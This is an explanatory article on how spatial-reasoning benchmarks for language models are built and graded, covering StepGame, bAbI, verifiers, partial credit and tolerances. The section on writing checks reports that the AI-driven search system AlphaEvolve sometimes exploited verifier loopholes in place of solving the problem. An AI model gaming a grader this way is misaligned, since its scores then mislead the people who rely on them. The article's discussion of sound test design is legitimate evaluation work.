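# Spatial reasoning tests for language models: what geometry and planning benchmarks measure

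## What spatial tests ask, and how they differ from verbal and arithmetic tests

A spatial task is one whose answer depends on where things are, how they are shaped or connected, or how they move. Examples include finding a way through a maze, packing boxes into a crate, and working out from a description of the roads which of two towns lies further north. Researchers give language models such tasks to find out whether a model can keep a consistent picture of an arrangement and act on it. Many of these tests use text alone, with sentences or coordinates in place of a drawing.

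A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of writing, and then train it further to follow instructions. Many models released since late 2024 also generate working before the final answer, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, count a model as a reasoning model only if it reports using them. They tested 28 models on a set of 5,760 questions about compass directions. OpenAI's o1 used more reasoning tokens when the answer was a direction such as north-east than when it was plain north, as expected if harder questions take more working. But o1 and two other models also used noticeably more on the questions they got wrong, so longer working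 does not indicate a right answer. One run of o1 through the questions cost $458.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, so it can be used to test different models in the same way. The grader, which applies the rule, can be a person, a second language model or an ordinary program. Programs are well suited to grading spatial tasks because positions and moves are easy to write in a machine-readable form.

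This kind of structured answer is called an artefact, such as the list "up, up, right, up" for a route across a grid. A verifier is a program that checks a finished artefact against stated rules. If the task is to cut a 6 × 6 grid into rectangles, the verifier checks the model's list of corners for overlaps and gaps, then passes or fails it. A simulator carries out the model's actions in a simulated world so that a grader can score the resulting state. If the task is to dig a basin that holds rainwater, the simulator lowers the ground where the model digs, adds rain and records where the water ends up. *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (Vira and Harris, 2026) uses both kinds of program across 22 tasks.

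### Why researchers test with spatial tasks

In a spatial task, many facts have to hold at once, and one local error can invalidate the whole answer. A room with ten pieces of furniture, for example, has 45 pairs of pieces, and no pair may overlap. If a model places nine pieces well but the tenth overlaps the sofa, nobody can use the plan. By contrast, an essay with one false sentence is still mostly a good essay. Spatial tasks appeal to testers mainly because a fluent answer that is right in most places still fails.

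They are also cheap to produce. Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022), in *StepGame*, built a generator of short text puzzles. Each puzzle has k sentences, every one of which gives the position of one letter relative to another, and ends with a question about two of the letters. The generator draws k + 1 letters from the alphabet, links them in a chain with a random direction for each link, and shuffles the sentences. Before any variation in wording, the number of different puzzles is

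(k + 1)! × C(26, k + 1) × 16^k × (k!/2) × 2 × C(k + 1, 2)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to pick m things out of n. The first two factors count the ordered choices of letters. The factor 16^k covers eight directions for each link, each of which a sentence can describe from either end. Then come the orders of the sentences, halved because a chain read backwards is the same chain, and finally the pair of letters in the question, in either order. One sentence gives 10,400 puzzles, two give almost 24 million and three give about 53 billion. A model cannot have memorised more than a sliver of them. And k doubles as a difficulty dial, because a larger k means more steps between the question and the answer.

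Answers to spatial problems are often far easier to check than to find. Finding a closed loop that visits every open square of a large grid once can take a long search, while checking a proposed loop takes a single pass along it. The grader therefore doesn't have to be better at the task than the model, and it doesn't need a stored answer. In StepGame, however, checking an answer from scratch takes as much work as finding it, and the grader is quick only because the generator kept the answer.

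None of these reasons is unique to spatial tests. A program can also generate unlimited arithmetic problems and set their difficulty by the number of digits, and one wrong carry spoils a long multiplication. But most school arithmetic is about as hard to check as to solve, since the grader checks a product by multiplying. (Factoring is an exception. It takes some searching to find that 8,051 is 83 × 97, and a moment to confirm it.) With code, running a program against tests takes much less work than writing it, and one misplaced character can stop the whole program from working. But new programming problems with trustworthy tests are harder to generate, and no single number sets their difficulty.

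Spatial tasks have all of these properties, and their rules fit into a few lines, which is a good practical reason to use them. This is weaker evidence that they measure something spatial, because a school timetable or a number puzzle has most of the same properties.

### The answer, the guess and the rules

The GSM8K benchmark consists of school arithmetic word problems whose answers are single numbers. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions on dozens of subjects. Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) distinguish spatial tests from both in *SpatialText*, arguing that neither benchmark isolates spatial reasoning.

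The clearest difference is the form of the answer. A GSM8K grader compares one number with another, and an MMLU grader compares letters. A spatial test may ask for a route of thirty moves, where each move depends on all the earlier ones, so a wrong third move shifts everything that follows. The tester can usually see where a route went wrong, but can learn almost nothing about the cause of an error from a wrong multiple-choice letter. Routes also add a new way to fail, since a model that has found the route can still lose the mark by writing it in the wrong format.

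Then there is the matter of luck. Blind guessing earns 25% on four options. Suppose a model really solves a share p of the questions and guesses the rest at a success rate g. Its expected score s is

s = p + (1 − p) × g, which gives p = (s − g) / (1 − g)

If a model guesses evenly among four options whenever it can't solve a question, a score of 40% corresponds to solving only 20% of the questions. This estimate is rough, because models do not guess evenly, but it shows how much guessing can contribute to a low score. When the answer is a list of ten moves, with four directions to choose from at each, there are 1,048,576 possible lists. If only one is correct, a blind guess succeeds less than once in a million tries. The odds are better where many routes reach the goal, and where the grader gives partial credit, a low-effort answer may earn some marks. Even so, the score a model can get without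 solving the problem is usually close to zero.

Many spatial tests lack this advantage because they use a fixed list of answers. Cohn and Blackwell's questions have eight possible answers and StepGame has nine, so their guess rates are 12.5% and 11.1%. Guessing affects low scores the most. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) reports StepGame scores between 12.73% and 14.85% for eleven small models trained on single-step compass questions, compared with 14.17% for the same model without that training. By the formula above, even the best of them solved only about 4% of the puzzles. Training on a full table of how pairs of directions combine raised the score to 18.43%, or about 8% solved, which is a real gain but means the model still guessed on most puzzles.

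A chemistry exam question depends on facts the model learned in training, whereas a well-made spatial task states its own rules in the prompt, the text that the tester gives the model. Even simple tasks need such rules. A walker starts at (0, 0), facing up the page, and is told to go right 2 and forward 1. If the directions are fixed to the page, the walk ends at (2, 1). If "forward" means whichever way the walker now faces, it ends at (3, 0). Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested models under both conventions, using only text so that errors in reading a picture could not be mistaken for errors in reasoning. When asked to put a given path into words, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model described every path correctly with fixed directions and 47% of them with directions that turn with the walker. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes under either convention.

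Spatial questions with more natural settings also require world knowledge. Somebody on the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, while somebody on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. Both situations occur in Cohn and Blackwell's questions, and skill with directions doesn't help a model that confuses lakes with islands. Jiang and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, in which a model uses knowledge instead of reasoning. It may put a bed next to a wall because the two words often occur together, without having worked out the layout of the room.

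Wording can also affect a model's accuracy on spatial questions. Cohn and Blackwell varied whether the traveller walked, drove or rode a unicycle, and some models' accuracy changed even though the correct answer did not. Five of their six question templates concern a lake, a park or an island, and the sixth concerns a road. GPT-4.5 preview answered every question from the first five correctly and every road question wrongly. Cohn and Blackwell concede that the wording of the road template could be better, but they doubt that this explains the gap, and they suspect that the model had seen their questions in training. Whatever the cause, scores on spatial questions put in words reflect language ability as well as spatial reasoning.

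### Whether spatial ability is a separate thing

Psychologists have reasons to distinguish spatial from verbal reasoning in people. In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed volunteers pairs of drawings of objects made from cubes and asked whether each pair showed the same object, rotated, or two different objects. The time volunteers needed increased linearly with the angle between the two views, as if they were rotating the object in their heads at a steady speed. This is hard to explain if people solve the task by comparing verbal descriptions, because a description of an object turned by 120 degrees is no longer than one of an object turned by 60. The other main evidence is that people's scores on different spatial tests tend to correlate more closely with each other than with their scores on vocabulary tests. The separation is only partial, since people who do well on one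 kind of test tend to do somewhat better on the other.

Human spatial ability also has several components. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* that the classical test batteries distinguish spatial perception, mental rotation and visualisation, and that later research traces spatial behaviour to several mechanisms.

The response times and correlations come from human volunteers with bodies, eyes and a lifetime of moving about, and these findings don't carry over to models. A language model gets most of its training from text. Questions about cubes and questions about vocabulary may or may not depend on different parts of the model, and the answer could differ from one model to the next.

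An and colleagues examined two families of small models from 2024. They recorded each model's internal activity during a task and fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to see whether it could recover the relevant spatial quantity from that activity. They scored the probe by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0 when the probe does no better than always predicting the average. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, working in English, the probe reached 0.37 for the relative position of objects and 0.40 for a location after a series of moves. It recovered nothing about the direction an object faces after a series of turns. The model's accuracy on the three tasks followed the same order, at 49%, 62% and 28%. That looks more like several partial skills than one spatial faculty. But the models were small and had to answer with a single token and no working, so the result is weak evidence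 of how a large model behaves when it can generate thousands of reasoning tokens.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an experiment on a model trained on images as well as text. The researchers separately damaged the pathway the model uses to generate images and the one it uses to understand input, then gave it StepGame puzzles in plain text. Damaging the image-generating pathway lowered accuracy by 18.4 percentage points on one-step puzzles and 16.8 points on five-step puzzles, but on the five-step puzzles, damaging the other pathway lowered it almost as much. The researchers think a model can solve a single step by looking at an imagined scene, while a long chain also requires following rules. The undamaged model scored only 32.4% at five steps and 19.2% at nine, which leaves little room to measure any loss. If they are right,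 adding sentences to a puzzle changes the mix of abilities it requires as well as its difficulty.

### From bAbI to StepGame

Early text tests show how easily a model can score well on a spatial task without reasoning about space. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks from researchers at Facebook. Like a software test, each task checks one small piece of behaviour. A simulated world produced the stories and the correct answers together, and the grader marked each short answer right or wrong. Two of the tasks were spatial. Task 17 described the positions of coloured shapes and asked yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a red sphere is to the right of a blue square. Task 19 described how rooms lie relative to one another and asked for a path between two of them. For example, if the kitchen is north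 of the hallway and the den is east of the hallway, the way from the den to the kitchen is west, then north.

These two tasks were among the hardest of the twenty. Weston and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%, but the eight methods they compared scored between 46% and 65% on the positional questions, where random guessing would score about 50%, and between 0% and 49% on the path questions. Later that year, Lee, He and colleagues (2015) reported near-perfect accuracy on both in *Reasoning in Vector Space*, using a hand-designed encoding of the relations. Networks that learned from examples reached similar accuracy within a few years. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) lists both tasks as solved by a language model combined with a program that learns logical rules, although the positional task required removing recursion from the learned rules.

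Shi and colleagues looked at why the learned networks did so well and found that many test items repeated the training data. In the positional task, 23.2% of test items also appeared in the training data. In the path task, 80.2% matched a training item once irrelevant sentences were ignored. Every story used the same four names, and no question needed more than two sentences. They built StepGame as a replacement, with many more names, eight directions instead of four, up to ten steps, distracting sentences, and wordings collected from crowdworkers. Five networks that had scored well on at least one of the bAbI tasks fell to between 11% and 13% at ten steps, about the same as guessing. Shi and colleagues' own network reached 21.5%.

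The replacement also had errors. In *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) checked its 214 sentence templates and found 14 whose meaning did not match the recorded relation. Puzzles with more sentences were more likely to include one of these templates. Among puzzles without distracting sentences, the share with at least one bad sentence rose from 7.64% at one step to 54.29% at ten. Some of the decline that earlier studies had attributed to models was therefore caused by errors in the test.

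After Li and colleagues corrected the templates, a steep decline in performance remained. Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026), in *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, still report that even strong models struggle with StepGame unless they get specialised prompting or reason step by step.

| Solver | Source | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
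| Relation Network, trained on StepGame | Shi and colleagues | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own network, trained on StepGame | Shi and colleagues | 85.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | Li and colleagues | 100% | 25% |
| Program that adds up the steps | Li and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The two trained networks were tested on puzzles with distracting sentences and the uncorrected templates, and GPT-4 was tested on only 20 puzzles per length, so its 25% represents five correct answers. It is also unclear how well people would do. Shi and colleagues call the task trivial for humans, while Li and colleagues suspect that ten steps would challenge people too, but neither claim is based on measurements. These caveats don't apply to the bottom row of the table.

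### Answering a question about space by addition

Suppose A is one step left of B, and B is one step above C. Where is A, seen from C? Write each sentence as a pair of numbers, steps to the right and steps up. The position of A relative to B is (−1, 0), and the position of B relative to C is (0, 1). Adding them gives

(−1, 0) + (0, 1) = (−1, 1)

so A is up and to the left of C. If C is in turn one step right of D, add (1, 0) to get (0, 1), and A is directly above D. Longer chains only mean more additions. At the end, each of the two numbers is negative, zero or positive, and the nine combinations are exactly StepGame's nine possible answers.

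Li and colleagues' program matches each sentence to its template, looks up the corresponding pair of numbers, and adds the pairs. It does this without representing the scene as a picture, and it makes no mistakes however long the problem is. Rajpal and colleagues write the same idea as equations, in which "A is left of B" becomes x_A + 1 = x_B and y_A = y_B, and use a standard solver to find coordinates that satisfy all of them.

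The trick depends on the words "one step". In everyday speech, "A is left of B" means only that A is somewhere further to the left. Read that way, the two sentences about A, B and C don't determine the answer, because B might be above C and also far to its right. In *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024) criticise bAbI and StepGame for using fixed distances and angles, which guarantee a unique answer but remove much of what makes real descriptions of space difficult.

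The same sum can be posed without reference to space. Ann has one fewer apple than Ben and the same number of pears. Ben has one more pear than Cara and the same number of apples. Ann therefore has one fewer apple and one more pear than Cara, which is (−1, 1) again. Solving this fruit problem involves all the calculation in the letter problem.

GPT-4 probably did badly at ten steps because it had trouble putting the sentences in order. They arrive shuffled, so before adding anything the solver has to trace the chain from one letter in the question to the other. It also has to keep track of direction, because "B is right of A" counts as +1 when the chain runs one way and −1 when it runs the other. Reading the sentences was probably not the obstacle, since even an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, misread only 2 of 200, and the small additions were unlikely to be the obstacle either. When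 Li and colleagues had GPT-4 assemble the chain first and then calculate coordinates along it, accuracy at ten steps rose from 25% to 95%, again on 20 puzzles. Their later paper concludes that ordering the chain is the main difficulty in StepGame and overshadows the spatial part. A non-spatial story with shuffled sentences would pose the same difficulty.

Fitting scattered facts into one arrangement may be exactly what spatial ability consists of, in which case the chain belongs to the task. There is some support for this view, since people given a long description often sketch it. Rajpal and colleagues also found that replacing the story with a text grid of the same scene raised StepGame accuracy by up to 42%. But a program places the letters on the grid, so the model receives a finished arrangement, and the gain is consistent with the chain being part of the task or separate from it. The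 question about A and C can be answered by addition alone, so the fact that a question is about positions does not settle which ability it tests. To find out, a tester would have to change one thing at a time, for example by keeping the letters and putting the sentences in order, or by keeping the sentences shuffled and replacing the positions with fruit.

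## Building a geometry task that a program can grade

A program can grade StepGame by comparing one word with another, because the model picks from nine answers that the tester listed in advance. A tester who asks for an artefact has no such list, because the reply can be anything the format allows. The program has to use rules, checks and tolerances to recognise correct answers, including ones the tester never thought of. The usual order is to state the rules, fix the output format, generate instances (concrete problems with their own numbers), write a reference solution, write the checks, choose between pass/fail and partial credit, and set the tolerances.

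Vira and Harris went through these steps for each of the 22 tasks in the Spatial Competence Benchmark. The tasks contain 285 subtasks and fall into three groups. In an axiomatic task, the answer follows from definitions. For example, the model gets labels for the four corners of a square and has to work out which borders between differently labelled regions must exist inside it. In a constructive task, the model designs an object that meets stated constraints, such as a dome of Lego bricks. In a planning task, the model chooses actions whose effects build up, as in Hyper-Snake, where a snake fills a grid of up to ten dimensions without running into itself.

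Most subtasks are separate instances, but the number per task varies widely. There are 40 pipe loops to lay out and only six solids to build from small cubes. In the task of designing a 3D-printed cage, the grader instead marks a single reply on nine points, each of which counts as a subtask.

### Rules and output format

Two Segments is among the simplest tasks in the benchmark. The model draws two line segments between points on the boundary of a unit square to divide the square into a stated set of shapes, for example one triangle, two quadrilaterals and one pentagon. Even this task needs a rule on whether a segment may end at a corner of the square, because four triangles are possible only by drawing the two diagonals.

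Testers also often fail to specify whether touching counts as a collision. Two boxes that share a face have not collided in any useful sense, but a program may treat them as colliding. *FloorplanQA* (Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 16,000 questions about furnished rooms, with the walls and furniture given as coordinates. In one question, a dishwasher could slide 1.96 metres before it hit anything. A model wrote a program to find the distance, but the program returned 0 because it counted the dishwasher's contact with its neighbour as a collision. If a tester makes the same mistake in the verifier, it will fail every correct reply to that question.

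The prompt also needs to state its conventions about direction and rotation, although this doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. In one constructive task, the model arranges tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces) so that their combined shadow fills a target shape. The prompt warns in capitals that each piece turns about the origin, not its own centre, but Vira and Harris still list confusion over this among the common mistakes. Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs* describes an 80-question test of 3D reasoning on which the best model scored 93.8%. All 16 models failed the same two questions, one about an angle that had to be positive when the target was on the left, and one about the direction of a step to the left. When every model gets the same question wrong, either the models share a weakness or the prompt doesn't specify the convention clearly, and the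 score doesn't show which.

A program should be able to read the output without interpretation. Vira and Harris mostly use JSON, a plain-text notation for labelled lists, and a feature of the models' interfaces that forces a reply to fit a given template. A reply to Two Segments is then four pairs of coordinates. If several lists mean the same thing, the format should allow only one of them. For example, there are 14 ways to label the corners of a square with two classes, using both, but these form seven pairs that differ only in which class has which name. Vira and Harris keep one from each pair by telling the model to call the first label 0 and the next new one 1.

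A tester who can't force a model to fill in a template, and relies on a written instruction instead, should count format failures separately from wrong answers. Rodionov and colleagues asked for a line beginning "Final answer", and their parser rejected between 0.03% and 3.09% of replies, depending on the model. When they took the last number or list in the reply instead, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.25 percentage points, so format explains almost none of the errors in their test.

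The required answer format probably explains more of the failures on Snap's vector questions. The model had to write its solution as a short sequence of named operations, and the scorer checked both the result and whether certain operations were present. Replies most often failed because they omitted an operation (usually the one that scales a vector to length 1), omitted the answer line, or reversed a sign or direction. Only a reversed sign or direction is plainly a spatial error. Omitting the scaling step can make the result wrong, but if the vector already has length 1, the step changes nothing and the reply fails only because of how the solution was written. The best models got 7 of these 12 questions right.

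### Generating instances

To see what a generator for Two Segments has to know, take the segments from (0.3, 0) to (1, 0.5) and from (0.7, 0) to (0, 0.5), with (0, 0) at the bottom left of the square. A point a fraction t of the way along the first is at (0.3 + 0.7t, 0.5t), and a point a fraction s along the second is at (0.7 − 0.7s, 0.5s). The heights agree only if s = t, and then

0.3 + 0.7t = 0.7 − 0.7t, which gives t = 2/7

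so the segments cross at (1/2, 1/7). Four regions meet there.

| Region | Its corners, in order | Corners of the square among them | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | (0.3, 0), (0.7, 0), (1/2, 1/7) | 0 | Triangle |
| Left | (0, 0), (0.3, 0), (1/2, 1/7), (0, 0.5) | 1 | Quadrilateral |
| Right | (0.7, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1/2, 1/7) | 1 | Quadrilateral |
| Top | (1/2, 1/7), (1, 0.5), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0.5) | 2 | Pentagon |

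The pattern holds for any two segments that cross inside the square and don't end at its corners. The boundary of each region runs from the crossing point along one segment to its endpoint, follows the square's perimeter to an endpoint of the other segment, and returns along that segment. Each region therefore has three corners, at the crossing point and the two endpoints, plus any corners of the square that lie on its boundary.

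The square's four corners are divided among the four regions, so the regions always have 4 × 3 + 4 = 16 corners in total. Four triangles have only 12, so they need segments that end at the corners of the square. A generator that picked shapes at random would soon produce a task requiring four pentagons, which is impossible because they have 20 corners. A task can also be impossible when the total is correct. Three triangles and a heptagon have 16 corners, but all four corners of the square would have to lie in one region. Both ends of one segment would then be on the same side of the square, so that segment would run along the edge without cutting anything off.

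Only four sets of shapes survive, and they are not equally hard to hit by luck. Suppose a model places all four endpoints at random along the boundary. Each is equally likely to land on any side, which gives 4^4 = 256 equally likely arrangements. In 144 of them, one side gets two endpoints, two sides get one each and the last gets none. If the segments cross, that always produces a triangle, two quadrilaterals and a pentagon. Four points can be joined in pairs in three ways, of which one makes the segments cross, so the chance of success is

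144/256 × 1/3 = 18.75%

This guess rate is higher than StepGame's, in a task where the model writes its own coordinates. Four quadrilaterals and the combination of two triangles, a quadrilateral and a hexagon each come up in 3.1% of random attempts. Two triangles with two pentagons come up in 1.6%. A tester who wants a low guess rate can choose the rarer targets.

Most generators also need a way to make instances harder. In the pipe task, the model lays unit lengths of pipe end to end to form a closed loop inside a square, from 3 pipes in a 1 × 1 square to 420 pipes in a 50 × 50 square. Models did steadily worse as the loops grew, with poor scores beyond the 35th subtask. They also did badly on subtasks 10 to 20, which are smaller but have most of the extra conditions, such as an exact number of crossings or a limit on the angle of each turn. Without these conditions, a model can space the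 pipe ends around a circle or wind them into a spiral.

Making a task larger can also change the method it requires. In Hide and Seek, the model has to place a crowd behind a building so that a sniper at a fixed position can't see anyone. Up to 40 people can stand in a line along the diagonal leading away from the sniper. Larger crowds don't fit in the line, so the model has to work out which parts of the ground are hidden. Models commonly found positions for two people and extended the pattern in a loop, without checking that everyone was still out of sight. A drop in the score above 40 people reflects the change in method as well as the larger crowd.

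### Writing a reference solution

A reference solution ensures that a problem can be solved and that full marks are attainable. Vira and Harris's box-packing task asks for the smallest container that holds a given set of boxes. One instance has 108 boxes with a total volume of 167,593, which isn't the product of three whole numbers greater than 1, so no container fits the boxes exactly. On such instances, a human-written greedy packing program fills at least 95% of its container, and the grader uses its result as the standard. Models' performance dropped sharply above about 20 boxes.

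A grading program can also reject a valid answer if the tester mistakes a known answer for the only one. In the cage task, the goal is to use as few printed parts as possible. The reference design uses ten, and the verifier accepts only ten. Nobody has shown that nine is impossible, but a model that managed it would fail the first check.

In one of the benchmark's constructive tasks, the model must choose 500 cells of a 20 × 20 × 20 grid with coordinates from 0 to 19. Their projections from above, from the front and from the side must each fill all 400 squares. No rotation or reflection of the grid may leave the set of chosen cells unchanged. The sum of a chosen cell's coordinates also may not contain the digit 7, which rules out 7, 17, 27, 37, 47 and 57.

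Three complete walls of the grid would fill the projections, but they take 1,141 cells. The least that could work is 400, with every cell filling a square of its own in each view. To get there, choose the cells for which

x + y + z is a multiple of 20

For any x and y there is exactly one such z between 0 and 19, so the view from above has no gaps, and removing any cell would create one. The same is true for any x and z, and for any y and z. The coordinates sum to 0 in 1 cell, to 20 in 228 cells and to 40 in 171 cells, which makes 400 cells in total, and none of these sums contains the digit 7.

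This leaves 100 cells to place and the symmetry rule to satisfy. The 400 cells already chosen stay the same if x and y are swapped, because the order doesn't affect the sum. Each of the six outer faces of the grid now has 20 chosen cells. One way to break every symmetry at once is to add one cell to the first face, two to the second and so on up to five on the fifth, keeping away from the edges so that no added cell lies on two faces. The remaining 85 cells can go anywhere in the interior with an allowed sum. The faces now hold 21, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 20 cells. Every rotation or reflection, except the one that leaves the grid unchanged, moves some face onto one with a different count, so none of them preserves the pattern. A program of about a dozen lines can write out the complete solution.

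Nobody has to picture a solid to follow this argument, so a pass is weak evidence of spatial imagination. The same condition could describe 20 teachers, 20 rooms and 20 hours, with 500 bookings arranged so that every teacher uses every room, and every teacher and every room is booked every hour. But someone might also find the answer by eye, by seeing that the cells with sum 20 form one slanted sheet, those with sum 40 form another, and the two sheets cover every view with one extra cell in the corner. Both methods produce the same list of 500 triples, and the verifier receives only that list.

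In one failed attempt at a 16 × 16 × 16 version of the task, the model used only coordinates from 4 to 12. With nine of the 16 possible values, no projection could fill more than 81 of its 256 squares. A correct answer has to reach the outer layers of the grid, but the model seems to have built something compact in the middle. It may have done so because it mistook the size of the grid.

### Writing the checks

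A verifier can check whether a reply has the required properties or compare it with a stored answer. Checking properties is usually safer, as the Delaunay task shows. A triangulation of a set of points divides the area they enclose into non-overlapping triangles with those points as corners. In a Delaunay triangulation, the circle through the three corners of each triangle has no other point from the set inside it. Engineers use these triangulations to build meshes because they tend to avoid long, thin triangles.

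The points A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (5, 3) and D (0, 3) form a four-sided figure, and either diagonal cuts it into two triangles.

The diagonal from B to D forms triangle ABD, which has a right angle at A. The centre of its circle is therefore the midpoint of BD, at (2, 1.5), and the squared radius is 2² + 1.5² = 6.25. The squared distance from the centre to C is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25, so C is outside the circle. A is also outside the circle through the other triangle, BCD.

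The diagonal AC creates triangle ACD, which has a right angle at D. Its circumcircle has its centre at (2.5, 1.5) and a squared radius of 8.5. The squared distance from the centre to B is 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5, so B is inside the circle. The triangle therefore fails, and the correct diagonal is BD.

If C moves to (4, 3), the figure becomes a rectangle and all four points lie on one circle, with centre (2, 1.5) and radius 2.5. No point lies inside that circle, so either diagonal gives a correct answer. A grader with one stored answer would fail a correct reply that used the other diagonal. Vira and Harris tell the model that the points are in general position, which means, among other things, that no four lie on one circle. They note that a stored answer is safe only after the tester has confirmed this. Their verifier checks that the triangles use valid points and cover the whole enclosed area,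 and that no point lies inside any triangle's circumcircle.

Those three checks can accept a wrong answer when four points lie on the same circle, as the rectangle's corners do. The two diagonals give four different triangles, all with empty circles. A model that listed all four would use valid points and cover the whole area, but the triangles would overlap. Adding up the areas catches the error, since the triangles total 24 and the rectangle has an area of 12. Overlapping triangles can't all pass the circle check if no four points share a circle, so the three checks depend on the tester keeping the prompt's promise that none do.

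Without tools, the three models that Vira and Harris tested scored 8%, 4% and 16% on this task. These scores are low, but probably too high to come from guessing. The typical prompt has eight points, and eight points in a convex ring can be divided into triangles in 132 ways, only one of which is right when no four points lie on the same circle. A model can also score this low while getting most triangles right. If an answer has eight triangles and a model gets each one right 73% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right about 8% of the time. Vira and Harris illustrate one reply in which the model returned six triangles where five were needed.

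When a condition is hard to check exactly, testers check a sample instead. For example, the gaps between the bars of the cage must be no wider than 10 centimetres. The verifier places 100 cubes, each slightly wider than 10 centimetres, at random positions in each part and fails the part if any cube misses the bars. Suppose a part has one oversized gap, and each cube has a 1% chance of landing in it. The chance that none of the 100 cubes lands there is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 cubes, the chance falls below one in 20,000.

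A model that answers a prompt once is unlikely to exploit a flaw like this on purpose, but the risk grows when a program searches for high scores over thousands of attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports such searches on 67 mathematical problems with AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes instead of solutions, for instance when a verifier checked a condition only at selected points although it had to hold everywhere. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to ensure that the score reflects the intended mathematics, since the search will raise whatever number the checking program returns. Training a model against a benchmark's verifier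 carries the same risk.

### Pass/fail or partial credit

The cell-filling task is pass/fail. A reply fails if even one of the 400 squares in one projection is empty, or if it has 499 cells. The score is easy to interpret because every pass is a complete solution, but all the models can score near zero, which makes it impossible to tell them apart.

Partial credit can separate answers that a pass-or-fail grade treats alike, but it can also reward answers that involve no real packing. In the packing task, the score starts from the share of the container that the boxes fill. A trivial but legal answer to the instance with 108 boxes puts them all in a single row, each with its longest side along the row. The row is 1,356 units long, and the largest box makes it 17 wide and 13 high, so the container has a volume of 299,676. The boxes fill 56% of it. Measured against a reference packing of 95%,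 this answer would score 59%. A tester who reports partial credit should first run a few trivial answers through the grader and publish their scores.

The size of each penalty also matters. In the shadow task, a reply loses 50% if tetrahedra pass through each other, which is physically impossible. It loses 75% if the four numbers that describe a rotation are not scaled correctly, an error that a program could fix with one division. Vira and Harris ask for correct scaling in the prompt, so the penalty is fair in that sense. But a model that gets the arrangement right and the scaling wrong scores lower than one that does the opposite.

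The case for graded scores is stronger when the aim is to find good answers rather than to measure a model. Georgiev and colleagues describe a search for arrangements of cylinders in which each touches all the others. They could have scored an arrangement by the number of cylinders that touch, but a score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful. Such a score helps a search because it ranks failed attempts by how close they are to success, whereas someone choosing a model to design a cage mostly needs to know how often its cages work.

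### Setting the tolerances

Computers round decimals, so a verifier that works with coordinates has to allow a small error. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is not exactly 0.3, and rounding can place the fourth corner of a rectangle slightly inside the circle through the other three. A strict verifier would then reject a correct triangulation. To avoid this, the verifier can reject only points that are inside the circle by more than some tiny distance.

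A tolerance that allows for rounding can also change the result. Suppose a reply to Two Segments moves the end of the first segment from (1, 0.5) to (1, 0.9995). Strictly, the top region is still a pentagon, with a very short side next to the corner of the square. If the verifier treats points within 0.001 of each other as the same, that side disappears, the pentagon becomes a quadrilateral, and the reply no longer meets the target. Because the model chooses the coordinates, an instance generator can't prevent this, but the prompt can by setting a minimum distance from the corners.

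Tolerances matter most where scores are close together. A standard problem for AlphaEvolve and similar systems is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276 with a verifier that allowed no overlap. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.63598308 with a verifier that allowed errors of up to 0.000001, and notes that this is a slightly different problem. Shrinking each of the 26 radii by 0.000001 makes that arrangement strictly valid and lowers the sum by 0.000026 to 2.635957, which is still higher than AlphaEvolve's result.

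Their lead over a third system is only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of what the allowance could add to a total. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that system's packing, which was found with the same allowance and which Wang and colleagues list at 2.63598283. Shrinking each radius by 0.00000001 makes the packing strictly valid but lowers its total by 0.00000026, slightly more than the lead. Ranking the two packings would require putting both through the same strict check.

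The tolerances in the Spatial Competence Benchmark are much wider, and Vira and Harris use them for a different purpose, to decide how good an imperfect object has to be. In one task, the model joins two or more solids and returns the surface of the result, which gets full marks if its volume is more than 95% accurate. In the Lego task, the model builds a hollow dome, and 65% overlap with the ideal shape earns full marks. The lower figure is reasonable because no stack of bricks can follow the curve closely. The bricks are 32 millimetres long, and the dome's wall is only 30 millimetres thick in both the smallest and the largest instance. In Hide and Seek, the grader draws the sniper's view and deducts 0.005 for every pixel in which a person is visible.

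| Task | Reply | Score under the benchmark's rule | Score under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crossed cylinders, each specified as a 24-sided prism | Uses 12-sided prisms, 97% match | Full marks | 0 if the shape must be exact |
| The same | Uses 8-sided prisms, 92% match | Less than full marks | Full marks with a 90% threshold |
| Lego dome | 52% overlap | 80%, if the rescaling is a plain division by 0.65 | 52% without rescaling |
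| Lego dome | 80% overlap | Full marks, the same as for 65% | 80% without rescaling |
| Hide and Seek, 200 people | 199 hidden, one in full view | 0 | 99.5% if the grader counts hidden people |

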